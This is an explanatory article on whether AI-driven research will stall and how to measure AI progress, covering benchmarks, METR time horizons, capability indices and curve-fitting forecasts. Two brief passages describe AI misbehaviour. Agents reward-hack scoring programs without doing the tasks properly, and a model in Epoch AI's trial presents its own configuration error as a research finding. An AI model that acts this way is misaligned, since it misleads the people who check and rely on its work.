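# Whether AI-driven research will stall or become obsolete, and how to judge the course of AI progress

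## Deciding what would count as a stall

In AI-driven research, AI systems do part of the work of scientists, mathematicians and engineers, such as proposing hypotheses, writing code, searching for proofs or designing molecules. Between 2024 and 2026, AI-driven research became a substantial part of mathematics and of AI development. People disagree about how long the gains will continue. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the news had unsettled many in the industry. Earlier that month, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that, according to the latest findings of Stanford University's long-running study of AI, scaling (training ever larger models with ever more computing power) is hitting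 limits. The two reports do not contradict each other, because AI progress can "run out" in several senses.

### How AI takes part in research

Most of these systems start from a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a vast amount of text. Until 2024 such models answered more or less at once. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, first wrote out intermediate steps and checked them, which took much more computing power per answer. Developers train these "reasoning models" by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) say progress is therefore likely to be fastest where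 answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes the method as quite human. The model laid out the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them until only one was left, and made that one work using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics.

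An agent is a model with access to tools, working in a loop. It writes a program, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. In AI research, the program is often itself an experiment, such as training a small model with one setting changed and comparing the scores. Agents can also work in groups. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Agents have become more reliable but are still prone to basic errors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a person or a program has to check their work.

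In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Genewein and colleagues cite a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Drugs and battery materials have no equivalent of Lean, so someone must make and test them.

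AI research differs from other fields in that its product is also one of its tools. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI systems have already found better algorithms for running data centres, designing chips and training models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude models wrote 80% of the new code the company adopted. Better models speed up work on their successors, which may speed up the work after that. This effect is limited because experiments need chips however quickly the code is written, and because the remaining problems tend to be harder.

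### Four claims about running out

The simplest claim is that capabilities stop improving, so that next year's best system solves only the problems this year's could. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. In their version, companies keep adopting existing AI, so use can grow for years after capabilities stop improving.

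Someone else may mean that capabilities still improve but each gain costs more. The usual example in AI is thinking time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) argued in January that it was affordable to go from no thinking time to about a minute per question, but that the world does not have enough chips to give every question a hundred minutes. He attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to this one-off gain, though by July he had concluded it mattered less than people had believed. The cost of reaching the best performance can also rise while the cost of matching earlier results falls sharply. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a difficult reasoning test; a year later it reached the same performance for $11 per question.

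A third complaint is that AI produces results that are never put to use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists had predicted, but more useful at the rate sceptics had predicted. The obstacle may be clinical trials, manufacturing or regulatory approval, where a more capable model makes little difference.

Finally, results may be put to use but soon be replaced by something better. Fast progress makes this more common. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a single capability index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models each set a new record on it, and a record lasted seven or eight weeks on average.

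An invented laboratory shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. It uses an AI system to design electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery, and tests each new version on the same 200 design problems. The system solved 80 in 2024, 110 in 2025 and 140 in 2026. The 2025 upgrade cost $3 million and the 2026 upgrade $6 million, so the cost of each additional solved problem rose from $100,000 to $200,000. Over those two years the system designed 40 electrolytes that worked in bench tests. The laboratory's only safety rig can test one a year, so only two reached a factory, and the second replaced the first after eleven months.

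In this laboratory each gain takes more resources than the last, most results go unused, and the first one the factory adopted was obsolete within a year. Yet capability rose by a steady 30 problems each year. A visitor who saw only the factory would report a stall and might recommend a bigger computer, when the laboratory needs a second test rig. No more than three of the claims can be true at once, because capability cannot both stop and keep improving on the same measure over the same period.

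### Terms for the shape of progress

A slowdown is a fall in the rate of progress. If the laboratory's system solves 30 more problems one year and 20 more the next, progress has slowed, although the total has gone up. A stall, or plateau, occurs when the rate falls close to zero and stays there, as it would if the system solved one more problem this year, none next year, and one the year after. A result or method is obsolete if it is still correct but people no longer use or need it because something better or more general has replaced it. For example, a correct sorting routine is obsolete if it runs in 1,000 programs one year and only 20 the next because a faster routine took over.

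METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes with a stated probability. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon's doubling time was about 131 days on data since 2023, and about 196 days over the whole series. A quantity with a doubling time of T days grows by a factor of 2^(365/T) a year, so these estimates correspond to yearly growth of about 6.9-fold and 3.6-fold.

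An exponential curve has a constant doubling time. A logistic curve, or sigmoid, starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. Another also starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first, but has a ceiling of 100. It follows the formula 100 / (1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ), where t is the number of years.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
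|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Logistic | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 72.1 |

The curves are hard to tell apart for three years, and any noise in the measurements would hide the difference. The logistic curve's largest yearly gain is 17, between years 6 and 7, when it is close to half its ceiling. Its growth then slows, and it counts as stalled from year 13 on, when it gains less than 1 a year.

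Epidemics follow roughly this pattern, because the infection eventually runs short of people to infect. Everyone agrees that exponential growth ends eventually, but it is hard to predict when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects forecasts that predicted the end of a trend too early, including United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off soon, when in fact they kept falling. A field can also pass through several S-curves in succession, as aviation did when jets replaced propellers.

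Feedback can instead make each doubling faster than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Genewein and colleagues discuss this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, as a possible result of AI improving AI. They add that in finite systems, frictions typically flatten such growth long before it reaches infinity, again producing an S-shape.

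### The stalls of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 several news outlets, whose reports are gathered in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, said that the leading laboratories had hit a wall. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training, the word-prediction phase, had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "There is no wall." Sutskever was describing the returns to scaling pre-training alone, and he said in the same interview that everyone was looking for the next thing to scale.

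The second announcement followed the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The subheading of The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) called GPT-5 "the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models has stalled". Cal Newport, who wrote the article, also argued on his own site, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, that newer training methods raised benchmark scores without large practical leaps. He quoted the critic Gary Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies calling the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. Marcus's remark is about how useful companies find the models, which is weak evidence for a forecast about capability.

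Epoch AI has since found that the top score on its index rose by 14 points per year once reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 per year for non-reasoning models. It also found that GPT-5, which scored 150.00, was almost exactly on the faster trend line, which was at 150.07 on the model's release date. Coding agents improved sharply from late 2025, and Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours.

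### What a testable claim must name

Much of the argument over these announcements was about impressions, which later results cannot contradict. A testable claim specifies a quantity, a period, a threshold and an expected rate.

Whether progress appears to have stalled can depend on which quantity is measured. Passenger aircraft levelled off at about 930 km/h, while the speed record for aircraft of any kind reached about 3,500 km/h. In AI, "the length of task a model can do" is just as ambiguous. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success and found that those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had measured on its own internal work.

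The period has to be long enough to cover ordinary gaps between releases. In Epoch AI's data, measuring from 5 March to 23 April 2026 would show a rise of 3.2 points, a pace of almost 24 a year. Measuring from 9 June to 13 August would show a stall, because no model beat the 162.48 points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in those nine weeks. A longer gap, of 104 days, came in the winter of 2024–25, in the middle of the fast trend.

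Few predictions of a plateau are specific enough to be proved wrong, but Hobbs and colleagues give thresholds. In their stall scenario, the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time levels off at 4 hours, double their estimate for late 2025, and is still 4 hours in mid-2030. In their slowdown scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer, and the length reaches two days by then. They published these scenarios in February 2026. By July, models were already completing tasks several times longer than 4 hours, so the stall scenario had proved wrong for software.

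To identify a slowdown, we need an expected rate that shows what the result would have been without one. Based on data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's trend implies that a record-setting model at the end of the year would score 169.9 points on the index, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3. A usable claim of a slowdown would then be that the highest score on 31 December 2026 will be below 166.2. A stall has to last, so a claim of a stall must cover a longer period. One such claim would be that the highest score will rise by less than 1 point between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, when the trend implies a rise of 14 points.

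## Choosing a measure of AI capability

A forecast in index points is useful only if the index still measures capability accurately as models improve. Every measure of AI capability converts test results into a number, and the conversion can make steady progress look like a plateau or hide a real plateau.

### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but no model can score above 100%, so any long series of scores forms an S-curve, even if the models improve steadily.

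Item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests, describes the effect exactly. Each test-taker has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a (how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers). The probability of a right answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1. Suppose every question on a benchmark has a = 1 and b = 0, and the best model's ability rises by 2 each year.

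| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability θ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Growth in ability never slows, yet the yearly gain in test score falls from 38 points to 10 and then to less than 2. Someone who started watching in year 3 would report a plateau. Mixing easy and hard questions stretches the S-shaped curve of scores over a longer period, but the test still has a maximum score.

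The best score on Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September, according to Latent Space. Measured in percentage points, progress slowed from an average of 7.5 a month before June to 3.2 a month after it.

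If all questions are alike, inverting the formula gives the ability behind a score p as its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The three FrontierMath scores correspond to −2.9, 2.0 and 3.7. Ability on this scale rose by 0.45 a month before June and 0.57 a month afterwards, so the apparent slowdown came from the ceiling on scores. The calculation cannot show that progress sped up, because Epoch AI revised the problem set after the launch and because log-odds are very sensitive near 100%. On a 50-question test, going from 25 right answers to 26 adds 0.08, while going from 48 to 49 adds 0.7.

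A benchmark is saturated when it has no room left to show improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench as scores at the limit of what those tests can measure. Such scores are still evidence that the model can do those tasks, but they can't be used to measure how fast its successors are improving.

The low end of the curve misleads too, because designers choose where it starts. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, excluded those that existing models could answer, which is partly why scores started low. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that they rose from 8.3% at first to 48.4% by February 2026.

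Errors in a benchmark matter most when scores are near the maximum. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%. In October 2026, Epoch AI examined eight benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. The wording of questions also affects scores. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured this by rephrasing the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of those it had missed.

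### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids the 100% ceiling by using human working time as its unit. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

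An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task properly. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented agent with h = 4 hours and β = 0.7, the curve gives these values:

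| Human time for the task | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Both come from the same two fitted numbers, so they are not independent measurements. If the agent improved only on 16-hour tasks, the fitted curve would become flatter, and its 80% horizon could fall even though it had not become worse at any task. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about two and a half minutes, but that figure is unreliable. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

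A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly.

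The most common criticism, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are contrived and METR's human testers are a small, biased sample. The objection about tasks is strong, and METR largely accepts it. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve colleagues, background knowledge and unclear goals. The objection about testers affects the individual horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. The trend would be distorted if the errors differed between short and long tasks. METR acknowledges in its note that this could have distorted its picture of 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human times.

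METR's January 2026 revision showed how much its estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of that change came from the tasks, since METR was largely re-testing models it had already measured.

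Within weeks the new set was also too easy, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. The intervals are wide because locating the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it, and these models failed too few. The range from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. That is too imprecise to detect a slowdown lasting a few months, and METR now labels every value above 16 hours unreliable.

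The time horizon therefore cannot exceed the length of the longest tasks in the set. METR raised this limit in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

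Even below the ceiling, equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between late 2023 and early 2025, when horizons went from 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the fast growth in that period may therefore be due to the use of time as the scale.

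### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to deal with saturation. It applies the formula for a single question to each benchmark, treating the benchmark as one large question with its own difficulty and discrimination. Models tested on two benchmarks make it possible to place both on the same scale. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0, a new one has difficulty 4, and both have discrimination 1.

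| Model's ability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the old test | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Score on the new test | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The old test barely separates the two strongest models, but the new one separates them clearly, and the scores of the models in the middle show how much the tests differ in difficulty. Epoch AI has only the scores, so it uses a computer to find the model abilities and the test difficulties and discriminations that together reproduce them best. This works even if most models have no score on most of the tests.

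The scale's numbers are a convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than one that scores 150, just as 22°C is not 10% hotter than 20°C. Differences between scores would still be meaningful if each point represented the same amount of capability across the scale.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the distances between models on the index depend on how the scale is defined. By assumption, the formula makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a test with a discrimination of 1 equal to one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% equal to two. Another S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption,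 the data give the order of the models but not the distances between them. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because the test's designers defined it that way.

Lewis concedes that changing the function would not change the overall result much. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 on, just as developers began training models for those skills. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks have about one and a half times the discrimination of the older ones. An index weighted towards the skills models are learning fastest will rise faster than a broader one. Epoch AI similarly warns that the measures showing the acceleration it found concentrate on programming and mathematics. The ECI is therefore good evidence that models are still improving,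 but weaker evidence of how much the rate of improvement has changed.

Another index shows how quickly the choice of tests can alter a result. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its index three times in about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* followed the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra:

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
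|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

A testable claim about an index has to name the version. A five-point lead became a tie between versions, though neither model had changed. Combining scores from different versions into one series would also make Fable 5.1 appear to lose 13 points.

### Reliability and real work

A model can score highly and still make mistakes that no competent person would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Errors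 in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The starting questions included only those that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. Small error rates still matter in long jobs. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a four-step job succeeds 89% of the time and a twenty-step job 54%. Research is often a long job in which errors accumulate this way unless something catches them.

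Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the output by hand to the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. The output on all the remaining tasks would still have needed rejection or revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, which caused 22% of runs to return nothing, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

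A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in Epoch AI's trial. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but its score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Epoch AI's trial is closer to real work, but it has only 11 equally weighted tasks, so going from 0% to 100% on one of them would raise a model's average by 9 points. The trial is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of their ranking or rate of progress.

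The Remote Labor Index is larger, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The highest rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In log-odds, that is a gain of 2.0, as large as going from 50% to 88%. Human evaluators are expensive, but AI judges could not replace them. The AI judges ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did.

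A project that meets 65% of its requirements and one that meets none both count as failures in such an index. Suppose a client accepts a project only if it meets all ten requirements, and an AI meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 65% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an acceptable project | 1% | 14% | 60% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern helps explain why models can become much more impressive before they become much more useful. It also means that the share of accepted work may stay flat for a long time before rising steeply.

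### Matching the measure to the claim

None of these scores includes cost, which is needed to judge whether gains are getting more expensive. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points, but TRT Haber put the average cost per task at $7.63 for Fable and $3.26 for Astra. Cost per task covers only running a model, so the cost of developing it needs a separate figure.

Capability tests also cannot show whether people adopt a result or how long they keep using it. To measure this, a materials laboratory would have to count the compounds in production and note when production of each one stopped. For models, the nearest equivalent is how long a top score on the index goes unbeaten, though companies can shorten that time by releasing the same improvement in smaller steps.

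| Claim | Suitable measure | Finding that would support the claim | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities stop improving | One version of a capability index, or a time horizon from a task set with many tasks the best models fail | The record stays almost flat for a year or more | Saturation, and too much weight on coding and mathematics |
| Each gain costs more | Total cost of each new record, alongside the cost of matching an old one | The cost per additional point keeps rising | Points may not be equal in size, and companies rarely publish development costs |
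| Results go unused | Share of complete projects that clients would accept, plus a count of results in use | Acceptable work increases while use does not | Adoption takes time, so recent results look unused |
| Better results soon replace them | Time from a result's first use to its replacement | That time becomes shorter | Frequent small releases shorten it without faster progress |

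## Testing a trend for a slowdown

Even with a suitable measure, fitting a curve to the scores to see whether it flattens works badly while the scores are still rising fast, because a quantity fairly near its ceiling can grow almost as quickly as one with no ceiling.

### Why early data hide a ceiling

A logistic curve assumes that the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If y is the quantity, K its ceiling and r its initial growth rate, the relative growth rate of y is r(1 − y/K). While y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. Suppose the doubling time starts at 4 months.

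| Share of the ceiling reached | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at the current rate (months) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 8 | 16 |
| Doublings left | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened by only about two weeks, yet just 3.3 doublings remain.

The levels are no easier to tell apart. When a logistic curve that started at 1% of its ceiling reaches half its ceiling, an exponential curve with the same start is only twice as high. METR's estimate for a single model has typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, so one measurement might not be enough to detect even that difference.

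*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to early observations carrying a lot of information about the growth rate r but hardly any about the ceiling K. The reverse is true of late ones. Better measurements may not help. If growth stays fully exponential until it reaches half the ceiling, two curves with different ceilings are identical up to half the lower one, so even perfect data from that stretch cannot show which curve is the right one.

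Fits to early data also tend to predict a slowdown too soon. They place the inflection point, where gains stop growing and start to shrink, close to the date of the forecast, and their estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 forecast 14.12 million COVID-19 infections in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Astral Codex Ten's collection of such cases also includes solar power, where successive World Energy Outlook forecasts expected new installations to level off, but deployment kept growing at the same rate.

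The best protection is knowledge from outside the series. A disease, for example, cannot infect more people than there are. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a curve with a ceiling of 1 and fitted it using five noisy points from before the inflection. Over 500 runs, their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to infer the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. Nobody knows whether AI's time horizon has a ceiling, or what it would be. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, since small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

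### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A better way to judge a curve is by how well it would have predicted later results. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 to find out whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means a constant doubling time. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

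Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five (a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola) could curve upwards but not downwards.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured the errors on later results, then added one more result to the fitting data and repeated the process. It chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after the fitting data ended.

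This example of the method uses six invented half-yearly scores: 120, 123, 126, 133, 140 and 147. One rule fits a straight line to all the scores so far, and the other repeats the latest half-year's gain.

| Scores used | Actual next score | Straight line | Latest gain repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 133 | 129 | 129 |
| First 4 | 140 | 136 | 140 |
| First 5 | 147 | 143.4 | 147 |

Neither rule predicts the break after the third score, but repeating the latest gain adapts to it immediately. That rule's typical error (the root mean square) is 2.3 points, against 3.9 for the straight line. With noisier scores it could easily do worse than the line, because it would treat every lucky result as a trend. Testing on later data can reveal this overreaction even when a rule fits past data closely, because overreacting increases the error on later scores.

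Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across the three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so the exact rate of growth remains uncertain.

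WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. This may be because developers have not concentrated their training on such restricted conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures that agree mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they are weak evidence about work that is hard to check. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI looked for breakpoints and found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the release of o1, and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024.

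Epoch AI designed its study to detect acceleration. The line with a bend and the pair of lines could have turned downwards, but none of the eight curves could flatten gradually towards a ceiling. Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight when it chose the pair of lines, because by 2026 the importance of reasoning models was already clear. To test for a slowdown, researchers would need to include curves that flatten and choose them before the results come in.

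### The case for a plateau

Two months before Epoch AI's study, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. METR had fitted a sigmoid to earlier data and put the inflection point far in the future.

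Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. As they acknowledge, the comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% error is 1 minute on a 5-minute horizon and about 35 minutes on a 173-minute one, which become 1 and about 1,200 when squared. The sigmoid therefore fits the last few AI models closely, and the early ones barely affect it. It also has one more adjustable number than the exponential, and they measured both errors on the data used for fitting.

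The last few horizons were too uncertain to date an inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025), with an interval from 48 to 165, and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025), with an interval from 48 to 235. The supposed inflection falls between these two models. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

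Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, the time horizon is a base ability multiplied by a reasoning factor, and each follows its own sigmoid. The horizon can therefore keep growing after one component has flattened. If base ability stays at 10 minutes while the reasoning factor goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the horizon still doubles each time, from 10 minutes to 80. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections keeps growing, at a gradually declining rate, until the last component has passed its inflection. It then levels off unless a new component is added.

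When fitted to METR's data, this model placed the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its projection stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. The plateau follows from the assumption that nothing comparable to reasoning will be invented, and Ge and colleagues say the data can't show whether that is true. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still describes the aim as exposing the fragility of other forecasts rather than establishing a rigorous one.

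### How the forecasts fared

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the paper at the top of his list of misjudged plateaus because the next model released landed well off the sigmoid. An earlier warning was METR's December 2025 estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models.

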